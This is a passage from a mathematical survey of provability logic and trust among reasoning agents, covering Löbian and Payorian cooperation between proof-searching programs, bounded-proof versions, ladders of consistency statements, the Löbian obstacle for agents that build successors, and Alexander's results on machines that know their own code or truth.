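1. Suppose that a and b are both provable. Then a ∧ b is provable, and so is □c → (a ∧ b). By its rule, C cooperates. PA therefore proves (□a ∧ □b) → c.
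2. Now suppose only that a is provable. By P3, PA also proves □a, and with step 1 this gives a proof of □b → c. Since a is provable too, PA proves □b → (a ∧ c), so B cooperates. The same argument with B and C exchanged shows that C cooperates. PA therefore proves □a → (b ∧ c).
3. This is what A's rule requires, so A cooperates. Its cooperation is now provable, and by step 2, B and C cooperate as well.

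The method extends to larger groups by induction, and each extra member adds another layer of suppositions. This argument uses P3, unlike the proof of Critch's theorem.

In Payor's last construction, a shared leader makes the decision. Let x be the sentence "the leader activates". Each member cooperates if it proves x, and the leader activates if it proves □x → g ("if my activation is provable, everyone will cooperate"). The members' rules together imply this conditional, so the leader proves it and activates. PA can verify this, so every member proves x and cooperates.

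This is the easiest version to check, but it puts all the responsibility on the leader. If the leader activated without checking the members' rules, those who follow the rule would cooperate even if another member was going to defect. Payor warns that centralised arrangements can be manipulated when the verification is unreliable, and does not clearly prefer the leader to the version in which everyone checks. In both versions, the members only have to prove what the others will do under the rules, not that the leader or anyone else is sound.

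### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot of 2014 cannot be run in practice. It defects if no proof exists, but a search through infinitely many possible proofs can never establish that none exists. A practical version, FairBot_k, stops after checking all the proofs of at most k characters. Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, because it does not limit the length of the proof it guarantees. A proof that two of these bots cooperate might therefore exist but be too long for either to find.

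Critch's 2016 paper solves this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Here □_n φ means "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves, for all k at once, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold k̂, it also proves p(k) for all k greater than k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on how many characters it takes to verify a proof. If φ has a proof of n characters, proving that such a proof exists may take more than n characters, and Critch calls the function that bounds this length the proof expansion function. For proof systems designed for easy checking, Critch expects the length to be roughly proportional to n. In that case, f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k.

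The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log k characters. Suppose the system has a proof of N characters that something holds for every k above the threshold. It can prove the result for a particular k by adding a few lines that substitute that number into the general result. The new proof has at most about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. N does not depend on k, so for large k the total is far smaller than k. For example, 10^100 has only about 330 binary digits.

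Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". The program's definition lets the system prove □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k. Here f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k, so the theorem applies. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate once k is large enough. If k is too small for them to complete a proof, both defect. Critch proves that the threshold exists but does not calculate it.

The programs don't have to be copies. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can prove, within its budget, that its opponent cooperates. The budget includes an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough, even if they have different budgets and were written in different styles.

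Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a concrete proof system for such programs and formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other 1. They measure proof length by counting symbols. They prove, among other results, that two bounded FairBots cooperate for every sufficiently large k. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. Earlier in 2026, Berns had formalised the version without limits on proof length.

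Duclaux and colleagues also show why it is harder to prove that a search fails than that it succeeds. Their program AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Since the system is sound, there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true, but its shortest proof has more than k symbols. A program with a budget of k cannot always prove within that budget that another search with the same budget fails.

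This affects games against, for example, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. That program will cooperate with FairBot_k, but only because its search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k would have to prove within k symbols that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the length of consistency proofs. For each n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. They leave open whether such a consistency proof can be about n symbols long. If FairBot_k could find the proof it needs, the answer would be yes. FairBots can therefore prove their own cooperation without proving even this limited form of consistency.

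### Whether Payor's route differs from Löb's

Payor's lemma has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem and uses fewer facts about □, which might suggest that it establishes more. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) reads □x as belief in x, □x → x as the reliability of that belief, and □(□x → x) as trust, meaning belief that the belief is reliable. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that has trust regarding x also believes x. By Payor's lemma, a reasoner believes x if it can prove that trust regarding x implies x.

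For provability, trust and belief in this sense are equivalent. Line 2 of Payor's proof shows that □x implies □(□x → x), and Löb's theorem, proved inside the system, gives the converse. We can therefore replace □(□x → x) with □x in Payor's hypothesis, which turns it into Löb's. Both hypotheses hold for exactly the sentences the reasoner already proves. Neither result adds to what is provable, but each lets us recognise that a sentence is provable without first writing out a proof.

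Demski notes that this equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, so it could fail if □ meant something other than provability. That is one reason for interest in probabilistic versions of the lemma, such as the one in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023).

A similar question arose about programs. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, considers a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove its opponent would cooperate if its own cooperation were provable. In symbols, this is a ↔ □(□a → b). The post calls this program a Payorian FairBot and analyses it with Kripke models, which consist of possible worlds, some visible from others. The sentence □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it. To prove a sentence, we can assume it is false at some world and look for a contradiction.

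Suppose A and B are both Payorian FairBots and A defects at world 0. By A's definition, B must then defect at some world 1, visible from world 0, where □a is true. By B's definition, A must then defect at some world 2, visible from world 1, where □b is true. But because □a is true at world 1, A cooperates at world 2, which is a contradiction. The post describes the reasoning as "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done." Its author's proof for the original FairBots needed an auxiliary sentence and worlds four steps deep.

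*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates this argument without possible worlds. Say that I betray you if I defect even though there is a proof that you cooperate. The paper redefines a fair player as one that defects exactly when it cannot rule out being betrayed. If there is a proof that you cooperate, I can rule out that you betray me, so if I am fair, I cooperate. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. If you know that I am fair, you know that I won't betray you, so you cooperate.

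However, the new program turned out to be the original FairBot, as reported in the July 2026 sequel to the Kripke post, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) explains how to prove this by substituting the original definition, □b, for a in Payor's condition and verifying that the result is a theorem of provability logic. Equations of this kind have only one solution up to provable equivalence, so the two definitions describe the same behaviour.

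A program A that satisfies Payor's condition, a ↔ □(□a → b), cooperates exactly when b is provable, as the original FairBot does. The proof does not use Löb's theorem. If b is provable, then □a → b is provable too, so A cooperates. The converse also needs P3. If A cooperates, then □a → b is provable, so PA proves a by P3. By P3 again, PA proves □a, which together with □a → b gives a proof of b.

The other direction does use Löb's theorem. If we start from a ↔ □b, we have to show that a proof of □□b → b would yield a proof of b. Since PA also proves □b → □□b, it would prove □b → b, and Löb's theorem then gives b. So we can prove by elementary means that two FairBots cooperate if we define them in Payor's way, but we need Löb's theorem to show that programs defined in the original way meet Payor's definition.

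Payor, who had already noticed that the constructions were closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed, proves the theorem using the idea of a shared leader. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and let x be a sentence equivalent to □(x → φ), which the diagonal lemma provides. We can think of x as a leader that activates if it proves that its activation leads to φ. PA proves each line below.

1. x → (□x → □φ), by P2.
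2. x → □x, by P3, since x is equivalent to a claim that something is provable.
3. x → φ, from lines 1 and 2 and the hypothesis.
4. □(x → φ), from line 3 by P1.
5. x, from line 4.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem thus has a proof about as short as that of Payor's lemma, though it also needs P3 and an auxiliary sentence. For programs that reason with ordinary proofs, Payor's lemma gives a simpler explanation of the same cooperation but does not extend what a group can establish.

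A program can cooperate with itself and avoid exploitation without being FairBot. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes one that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so that a ↔ □□b. Two such programs cooperate, by Löb's theorem. If PA is sound, neither can be exploited, because applying soundness twice gets us from □□b to b. But the program is not provably equivalent to FairBot, and some opponents treat the two differently.

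### Why the method does not reach consistency

The members of a group can make it true that they cooperate. We can test whether the same method could show that they are consistent by substituting a consistency claim into Payor's lemma. Let □ be provability in a theory T, and let x be Con(T). To apply the lemma, T must first prove its hypothesis, which is now

□(□Con(T) → Con(T)) → Con(T).

This hypothesis is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, the conditional holds because its conclusion is true. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including □Con(T) → Con(T), so the conditional has a true premise and a false conclusion, and it fails. T can prove this equivalence using only P1 and P2. To prove Con(T) by Payor's lemma, T would therefore first have to prove Con(T), which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

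With cooperation, the members' rules provide the hypothesis, because each member cooperates when it finds the right proof and everyone can check that it will. No such rule connects a proof of Con(T) with the truth of Con(T), since finding the proof would not remove a contradiction from T's axioms.

Using a group does not change this. Let x be the sentence "every member is consistent", and suppose that every member proves E(Ex → x) → x. By Payor's lemma for consensus provability, every member then proves x, and so proves its own consistency. Every member is therefore inconsistent.

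Agreement would not help T prove the soundness schema either. If x is an instance of the schema, □φ → φ, the lemma could at most show that T proves x, and T proves x only if it already proves φ.

If members could revise their axioms in response to what they prove, their consistency would depend partly on their behaviour. For example, a member might drop an axiom after finding a certain proof. But if the final axioms include PA and a program can list them, Gödel's second theorem still applies to the resulting theory under that listing.

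Adding a consistency requirement can prevent an agreement that would otherwise succeed. One of the programs discussed under *Is there only one FairBot?* cooperates exactly when PA is consistent and proves that the program's opponent cooperates, so that a ↔ (□b ∧ Con(PA)). Suppose two of these programs, A and B, play each other. For A to cooperate, PA must prove b. But b implies Con(PA), so PA would also have to prove its own consistency. Since PA is consistent, it has no such proof, and both programs defect even though the added condition is true.

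Consistency also matters when FairBot defects. Suppose B is DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that b is false, so a proof of b would make PA inconsistent, and PA can verify this. FairBot's cooperation is then equivalent to □⊥, and its defection to Con(PA). PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and would cooperate too. In a comment on the Kripke post, its author describes being surprised that such an obvious defection required assuming consistency. Payor's definition requires the same assumption because it describes the same program.

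Two FairBots thus cooperate whether or not PA is consistent, because PA proves that they will and they find the proof. FairBot can defect only if PA is consistent, because it defects when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and an inconsistent system proves every statement.

Programs that need to predict a refusal must therefore use a stronger theory. Bárász and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which takes advantage of opponents that would cooperate with anyone. It cooperates only if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and in PA+1 that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom Con(PA). It proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot meets the second condition.

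The program defined by a ↔ □□b fails PrudentBot's second test. It defects against DefectBot only if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is equivalent to PA+1 being consistent. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects against a program that would never have exploited it. To recognise the program as safe, PrudentBot would have to run the second test in a theory that proves PA+1 consistent.

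## The view that trust must run from stronger reasoners to weaker ones

The no-circle theorem rules out chains of endorsements that lead back to where they started, but it allows any number of endorsements in one direction. A group can therefore have a lot of provable trust if its members are ranked by strength and each endorses only weaker members. On this view, nobody can endorse the strongest member.

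### The ladder of consistency statements

The simplest ranked group starts with PA and adds one consistency statement at a time:

- P₀ is PA.
- P₁ is PA + Con(PA).
- P₂ is PA + Con(P₁), or in full, PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)).

P₁ weakly endorses P₀ because Con(P₀) is one of its axioms. P₂ weakly endorses P₁ for the same reason, and it also endorses P₀ because weak endorsement is transitive. The sequence continues with P₃, which is PA + Con(P₂), and so on, with each new member endorsing all the earlier ones. If PA is sound, so is every member, because each added axiom is then true.

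No member can prove its own consistency or that of any member above it. PA cannot even prove that P₁ is consistent if PA is. If it could, P₁ could combine that proof with its axiom Con(PA) to prove its own consistency. Each member therefore assumes more than the one below it.

Two consistent reasoners cannot endorse each other, so a group of n members can have at most n(n − 1)/2 endorsements, one for each pair. A ladder reaches this maximum, with 3 endorsements among three members and 45 among ten.

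No member endorses the top one, and adding P₃ above P₂ would only leave P₃ unendorsed instead. The top member also most needs endorsement, because it proves everything the others prove and is therefore inconsistent if any of them is. The ladder is useful mainly to someone who already accepts the top member, because that member can use lower members' results without having their proofs.

The endorsements on this ladder are all weak, so a member can rely on lower members' claims that every number passes some mechanical check, but not on their theorems in general. Strong endorsement requires infinitely many extra axioms, so a ladder of strong endorsements has to add a whole schema at each rung. Let S₀ be PA, and let Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus the soundness schema for Sₙ. If PA is sound, so are all these theories. A reasoner using S₁ can accept any sentence once it learns that PA proves it, and a reasoner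 using S₂ can do the same with S₁'s theorems.

The meaning of "stronger" depends on the kind of endorsement. A strong endorser proves everything the other member proves, plus that member's consistency. A weak endorser may not prove all of this. For example, P₁ endorses the doubter D but rejects D's extra axiom, so it is stronger than D only in the sense that PA can prove "if P₁ is consistent, so is D" but not the converse.

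Strong endorsement also passes on errors. A reasoner that strongly endorsed D would accept D's theorem that D is inconsistent. It would also prove Con(D) from the soundness schema, so the reasoner itself would be inconsistent. Since the member at the top of a strong ladder accepts the theorems of everyone below, one false axiom anywhere in the group makes the top member unsound.

The ranking can also branch. S₁ can strongly endorse a hundred members that all reason in PA, but none of those hundred can endorse another, because PA would then prove its own consistency.

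### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ran into the same restriction in 2013, when they studied agents that build other agents. They wanted a design that "tiles", meaning that an agent with the design would approve building agents very like itself, which would approve others in turn. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the same problem, connects it to the broader question of "when can one intelligence trust another?"

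Consider an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and searches for proofs in a theory B. The agent cannot examine every action the successor might take, since the successor will face situations that the agent has not foreseen. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action b only if B proves "b is safe".
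2. If B proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's design. Step 2 is part of the soundness schema for B. Suppose that B is the agent's own theory, A. By Löb's theorem, A can prove "if A proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if A proves that b is safe. So if A could prove step 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including harmful ones. Limiting step 2 to claims about safety does not help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately.

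A stronger successor is no easier to approve. If A can verify that B proves everything A proves, then trusting B about an action implies trusting A about it, and Löb's theorem applies again. The agent can therefore use this argument only for a successor with a weaker theory. An agent that reasons in S₁₀ can build one that reasons in S₉, which can build one that reasons in S₈. After ten generations the successor reasons in PA, and it cannot approve another agent that reasons in PA.

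LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page defines the Löbian obstacle as the inability to form this kind of trust when all the agents share the same axioms. An exact copy of a safe agent is equally safe in the same situation, but the agent's standard of proof prevents it from approving the copy. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* examines a model in which some simple designs fail to justify "even obviously safe rewrites" for this reason. Other simple designs in the model are so permissive that an agent can put off an important task forever.

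The obstacle arises only if trust requires a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### What one machine can know about itself

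So far, every reasoner has known exactly which program lists the theorems of the reasoner it endorses. Logicians have also studied reasoners that lack this knowledge, starting with a single machine that reasons about itself.

The machine, M, uses the language of arithmetic with one new symbol, K. The formula Kφ means "M knows φ", and M knows whatever follows from its axioms. The symbol □ abbreviates a formula about numbers, but K does not, so M can connect K to arithmetic only through axioms about its own code, which is a program that lists what M knows. Let Lφ be the arithmetical claim that a particular program lists φ. M knows its own code if it has the axiom Kφ ↔ Lφ for every φ, and it knows its own truth if it has the axiom Kφ → φ for every φ.

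A truthful machine cannot have both sets of axioms. William Reinhardt gave a version of this result in 1985, and the argument resembles the proof of Gödel's theorem. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which M proves G ↔ ¬LG. M also proves each line below.

1. LG → KG, because M knows its code.
2. KG → G, because M knows its truth.
3. G → ¬LG, by the choice of G.
4. ¬LG, from lines 1 to 3.
5. G, from line 4 and the choice of G.

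If the program lists what M knows, it lists G. M can confirm this by running the program, so M proves LG, which contradicts line 4. If the program lists something else, at least one of M's axioms about its code is false. In both cases M has a false axiom.

M can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know its own truth and also know that it has some code, as Reinhardt had conjectured. In symbols, M knows Kφ → φ for every φ, and for every formula φ(x) it knows

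∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ program e lists x).

M knows that such a program exists, but not which one. This blocks the argument above, because the diagonal lemma needs a formula about numbers, and without the program's exact code, M has no such formula equivalent to K. Carlson's proof, which uses difficult results about infinite ordinals, shows that no other argument leads to a contradiction either.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) proves the other half by constructing a truthful machine that knows exactly which program lists its knowledge but does not know that it is truthful. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a similar construction.

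The machine is hard to build because its axioms have to mention a program that lists the consequences of those same axioms. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a set of axioms that includes PA and the claim that program n lists the machine's knowledge. For most n this claim is false. But a computer can turn n into a program that lists the consequences of Σ(n), and Kleene's recursion theorem implies that for some n, program n and the resulting program list exactly the same things. For that n, the claim in Σ(n) is true. Alexander then checks that the other axioms are also true.

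Because this machine knows its own code, K behaves like ordinary provability, and Löb's theorem applies. The machine can prove Kφ → φ only for sentences φ that it already knows. The reasoners in the no-circle theorem are also of this type, since each box refers to a particular program.

### What members of a family can know about each other

Alexander's doctoral thesis, *The Theory of Several Knowing Machines* (2013), extended these results to groups. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) restates many of the thesis's theorems for an infinite family of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which can refer to itself and to all the others. Kⱼφ now means that Tⱼ proves φ, and Lⱼφ means that a particular program for Tⱼ lists φ.

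The members are ranked by an order ≺, where j ≺ i means that Tⱼ ranks below Tᵢ. Two members may be unranked relative to each other. Some program must be able to list all the pairs with j ≺ i. For his first two results, Alexander also requires the order to be well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending chain. He proves that, for each of the two descriptions in the table, there is a family of true theories that meets it.

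| What Tᵢ asserts about | Families that know every code | Families that know their own truth |
|---|---|---|
| Members below it | exact code and truth | exact code and truth |
| Itself | exact code | truth, and that it has some code |
| All other members | exact code | that they have some code |

In the families that know every code, Tᵢ has the axioms Kⱼφ ↔ Lⱼφ for every j and Kⱼφ → φ whenever j ≺ i. In the families that know their own truth, Tᵢ has Kⱼφ → φ whenever j ≺ i or j = i, but Kⱼφ ↔ Lⱼφ only when j ≺ i. It also asserts, for every j, that some program lists what Tⱼ proves. In both kinds of family, each member can fully trust every member below it. They differ in whether each member knows its own code or its own truth, which is the same choice that applies to a single machine.

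The proof for families that know every code shows why the order matters. Alexander uses the recursion theorem to choose correct codes for all the members at once. The only axioms still in doubt are those that assert another member's truth. Suppose Tᵢ has a false axiom. It must have the form Kⱼφ → φ, where j ≺ i, Tⱼ proves φ, and φ is false. Tⱼ therefore has a false axiom too. Repeating the argument gives an endless descending sequence of members, which is impossible in a well-founded order. So no member has a false axiom.

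That argument does not work for members that assert their own truth, because a false axiom in Tᵢ could then be about Tᵢ itself. Alexander extends Carlson's method to deal with this. He replaces Kᵢ with versions labelled by ordinals, where the version labelled α refers only to what follows from axioms with labels smaller than α. A labelled claim of truth is then always about a smaller part of the theory, so he can prove the claims one label at a time. He then shows that certain labels are interchangeable, which lets him erase the labels without making any axiom false.

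### Why the order must be well-founded

Alexander's third result shows that well-foundedness is necessary once the members can reason about computable ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, so after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a version of the argument that uses computer programs to name ordinals.

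A program counts as a name if everything it prints is also a name, and the names are the smallest set of programs that satisfies this rule. Each name refers to the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints only a name for 0 and then stops names 1. A program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω.

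A truthful member's height is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named by a program that the member can prove to be a name. Suppose that A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, which Alexander calls "total endorsement". A can then write a program P that prints every program B proves to be a name. Since A knows that B proves only truths, it knows that P prints only names and is therefore a name itself. P names B's height, and A can prove that P is a name, so A's height is greater than B's.

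If two members totally endorsed each other, each would have a greater height than the other, which is impossible. The same argument rules out longer circles and a member that totally endorses itself. It also rules out an infinite sequence in which each member totally endorses the next, since their heights would decrease forever.

This proof does not use the diagonal lemma. The only fact about names that the members need is that a program is a name if everything it prints is one. The proof requires the members to be truthful, whereas the no-circle theorem applies to all consistent reasoners, but it covers infinite groups that contain no circle.

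Alexander interprets height as a measure of intelligence. He acknowledges in later work that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals, and he notes that the theorem about endorsement does not depend on the interpretation. A member that knows another's code and truth always has the greater height, but a member can have the greater height without knowing these things, so a difference in height does not guarantee trust.

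### Orders with no bottom

This argument cannot be made if the members' language has no symbol for the set of names. Alexander's fourth result is that without such a symbol, some orders that are not well-founded allow both kinds of family in the table.

An order is workable if there are true theories that trust one another in the way the order prescribes. Every well-founded order is workable, and Alexander proves, without giving an example, that at least one other order is too. He shows that workability can be defined using only arithmetic and a predicate for arithmetical truth. If only well-founded orders were workable, that definition would also define well-foundedness, which logicians already knew cannot be defined with those resources.

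In such an order you can step downwards forever, but there are still no circles. If we add a symbol for the set of names and the basic axioms about it, the comparison of heights applies again, and at least one of the theories must be false. Whether an order works therefore depends partly on what its members can express.

### Can equals trust each other?

Suppose two members, A and B, each know the other's code and assert the other's truth. We can assume the codes are correct, since otherwise A or B already has a false axiom. Then, for every φ, A proves each line below.

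1. K_B(K_A φ → φ), because this trust in A is one of B's axioms, and A can check that B's program lists it.
2. K_A φ → φ, from line 1 and A's trust in B.
3. K_B(K_A φ ↔ L_A φ), because B knows A's code, and A can check this too.
4. K_A φ ↔ L_A φ, from line 3 and A's trust in B.

By line 2, A asserts its own truth, and by line 4, it knows its own code. No truthful machine can do both. A did not need to know its own code at the start, because it could learn the code from B. The same argument applies to B, so if the codes are correct, both machines are inconsistent.

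The argument fails if neither knows the other's code, because A can no longer check what B's program lists. Carlson's theorem implies that two equals can then assert each other's truth, at least if they are twins. Both twins have the same theory, which consists of everything Carlson's machine knows, with each K replaced by either K_A or K_B in every possible combination. Since the twins prove the same sentences, K_A and K_B mean the same thing, and every sentence that was true of the original machine is still true. Each twin asserts K_A φ → φ and K_B φ → φ, and knows that both have some code.

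This is a circle of trust between consistent reasoners, but not a circle of endorsement in the sense of the no-circle theorem. A asserts that B never proves 0 = 1, but A does not know which program B is. Someone who knew B's program could write Con(B) as a statement about numbers, and A could not prove that statement. A also could not make full use of B's work. If A calculated that some program lists φ, it could not conclude φ, because it would not know that the program was B's.

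Alexander's four results do not settle whether two members with different axioms can assert each other's truth in this way. In the families he constructs, members assert full truth only for themselves and the members below them. The conclusion of his 2013 paper lists another arrangement from his thesis. In it, each machine knows the exact codes of the machines below it, the truth of those machines and of itself, and "a slight weakening" of the truth of every machine, whatever its rank. Equals can therefore trust each other to some extent, but they cannot combine full trust with full knowledge of each other's codes.

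### Machines with two makers

A maker that writes a machine's entire program knows its code. If the maker also knows that the machine is truthful, the machine must have a lower height than its maker. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, concludes that a line of truthful machines, each built in this way by the one before, must eventually end. The Knight-Darwin Law is the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

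Several apparent ways around the result fail:

- **Copying.** A truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself. But it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know its own truth as well as its code.
- **Random choice.** A machine could choose at random among several designs. To know that the result will be truthful, it must know that every possible design is truthful, so all of them have lower heights than their maker.
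- **Speed.** The new machine may be much faster than its maker, perhaps too fast for the maker to simulate. This makes no difference to the proof, in which the maker reasons about the program without running it.

A machine with two makers could avoid this result. Suppose that X and X′ each write part of a new machine, Y, and keep their part secret from the other. Neither knows Y's full code, so the theorem does not require Y to have a lower height than either of them. Alexander suggests, but does not prove, that if X and X′ trust each other, both should be able to trust Y. He also notes that if a single earlier machine built both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would still have a lower height than that machine.

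The two makers also need some reason to trust each other, which Alexander assumes they have. If each knew the other's code, they could not both be truthful and assert that the other is truthful. They would have to keep their codes secret, as well as their parts of Y, and take mutual trust as an axiom, as the twins do. Secrecy can make this trust consistent, but it doesn't give either maker evidence that the other is trustworthy.

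## The view that a group can trust itself without a proof of its soundness

Twins that take each other's truth as an axiom are consistent, but neither has proved anything about the other. People rely on their own reasoning, and on their colleagues', without having proved it sound. On some views, if the members of a group can do the same, it may matter little that they cannot prove one another sound. Some proposals of this kind drop the proof, while others keep it but weaken the logic or cover only short proofs.

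### Relying on a logic without stating that it is sound

Morgan Rogers's blog post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* defends relying on a logic without proving it sound. An agent reasons in a logic whose symbols stand for things in its environment. The logic is sound for that agent if its rules lead from truths about the environment only to other truths. The rules alone cannot guarantee this, because soundness also depends on what the symbols stand for. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Rogers compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument justifies our expectations about the world.

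Every agent therefore has to rely on its logic without a proof that it is sound. Rogers calls this reliance a metalogical belief, a belief about L that is not a theorem of L. The agent starts with it as a hypothesis and revises L, or its interpretation of the symbols, when conclusions turn out false. The belief applies to proofs in L no matter who finds them, so A can accept B's proofs as readily as its own. If everyone in a group uses L, each member can rely on all the others without ranking them by strength.

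A commenter objected that this only moves the problem. Let L′ be L plus the statement that L is sound. An agent with the metalogical belief in effect reasons in L′, so it can trust agents that use L, but it cannot trust agents that share its belief, including itself, because they also reason in L′. Rogers replied that A only needs B to produce valid proofs in L, which B could do by manipulating symbols, without believing anything about L.

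The commenter then asked what difference the belief makes. If it does not change how the agent reasons, as Rogers had said, then the agent is the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, and it still cannot approve a successor like itself. The commenter proposed separating an agent's "aliefs", which it relies on when it acts, from the beliefs it would explicitly endorse. A chess program alieves the rules it applies but contains no judgment about whether they are right. Similarly, an agent built on L alieves L, but Löb's theorem prevents it from endorsing L. If trusting others means endorsing what they alieve, agents with the same logic cannot trust each other.

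Rogers rejected this definition of trust because it does not allow an agent to trust itself. The commenter answered that trust, in this problem, means being willing to hand over important tasks, and that if logical agents cannot do that, we should change the agents and keep the definition. For Rogers, trust covers only the proofs that B produces, and whether B will act as promised is a separate problem.

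The commenter's objection seems right for delegation. Once a proof has arrived, A can use the result without stating that the prover is sound. But to approve a successor in advance, an agent needs the premise that whatever the successor proves will be true, and a habit of accepting proofs does not supply that premise. The members of a group can thus use each other's results as they come in, but they can't conclude from this habit that the group will never go wrong.

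### Turning reliance into a rule for action

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes agents whose reliance does affect their behaviour. A machine M may perform some action once it has proved φ. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports a proof of φ. M can now prove □φ, but it cannot infer φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

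A simple remedy is to change the rule for acting so that □φ, □□φ, □□□φ and so on all permit whatever φ permits. M still does not infer φ from □φ, so the rule does not conflict with Löb's theorem.

When a result passes through several members, they need to keep count of the boxes. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* considers a prover that displays φ as soon as it has proved φ, □φ, □□φ, or any longer version. An observer who sees only φ on the display can prove that some version is provable, but not which one, and the rule does not cover that case. If the prover also displays the number of boxes, the observer can act, and can pass φ on with a higher number. A member that displays φ with the number 1,585 may have relied on one that displayed it with 1,584, and following the numbers down leads to a member who actually proved φ. Every member can reason in PA, whereas on a ladder of endorsements the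 members' strength decreases at each step.

Weaver shows that the simple rule still leaves gaps. M might prove "φ or □φ" without proving either part. It might also prove that every sentence in an infinite list is provable without proving that they are all true. For example, let ψ(n) say that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in M's theory. M can prove that, for every n, ψ(n) is provable, because either n codes no such proof, and a calculation confirms this, or it does, and the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But if M could infer that ψ(n) is true for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

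To fill these gaps, Weaver adds a symbol W for "assertible", so that Wφ means that φ has a perfect rational justification. One group of axioms allows the step from φ to Wφ, but no axiom allows the step back. Other axioms include the rule that if "φ or χ" is assertible, then φ is assertible or χ is. A final axiom is that all the main axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves, in a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. Under the new rule for acting, Wφ permits whatever φ permits. M can then infer "φ or Wφ" from "φ or □φ", and therefore Wφ, which is enough for it to act.

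The system cannot include the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W, because it could then use a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" to prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

If all the members of a group use this system, each can prove that every theorem of every member is assertible. This is a complete circle of endorsement, where endorsing a theorem means proving that it is assertible. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the circle is safe, because the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the underlying theory is the doubter D, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

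However, the members' endorsements contain less information than they seem to. As Weaver points out, the axioms remain true if we interpret W as applying to every sentence, including 0 = 1. The members therefore cannot prove that any sentence is unassertible, and their proof that all their theorems are assertible does not rule out that every sentence is assertible. The assurance of safety comes from Weaver's theorem, which assumes that the underlying theory is sound.

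Delegation remains difficult here too, because the rule for acting works for assistants that only prove theorems but not for successors that act themselves. Weaver's solution is a sequence of agents with slightly different standards. The first may act if it proves that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that the claim has κ₁ W's in front of it. Its successor needs κ₂ W's, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and so on forever. If the κs were ordinary whole numbers, the sequence would eventually have to end, so Weaver gives them no definite values. The axioms about the κs are still consistent, since ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of those axioms. Weaver concedes that this solution is nonstandard and thinks a standard one is unlikely.

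### Logics of knowledge and belief without introspection

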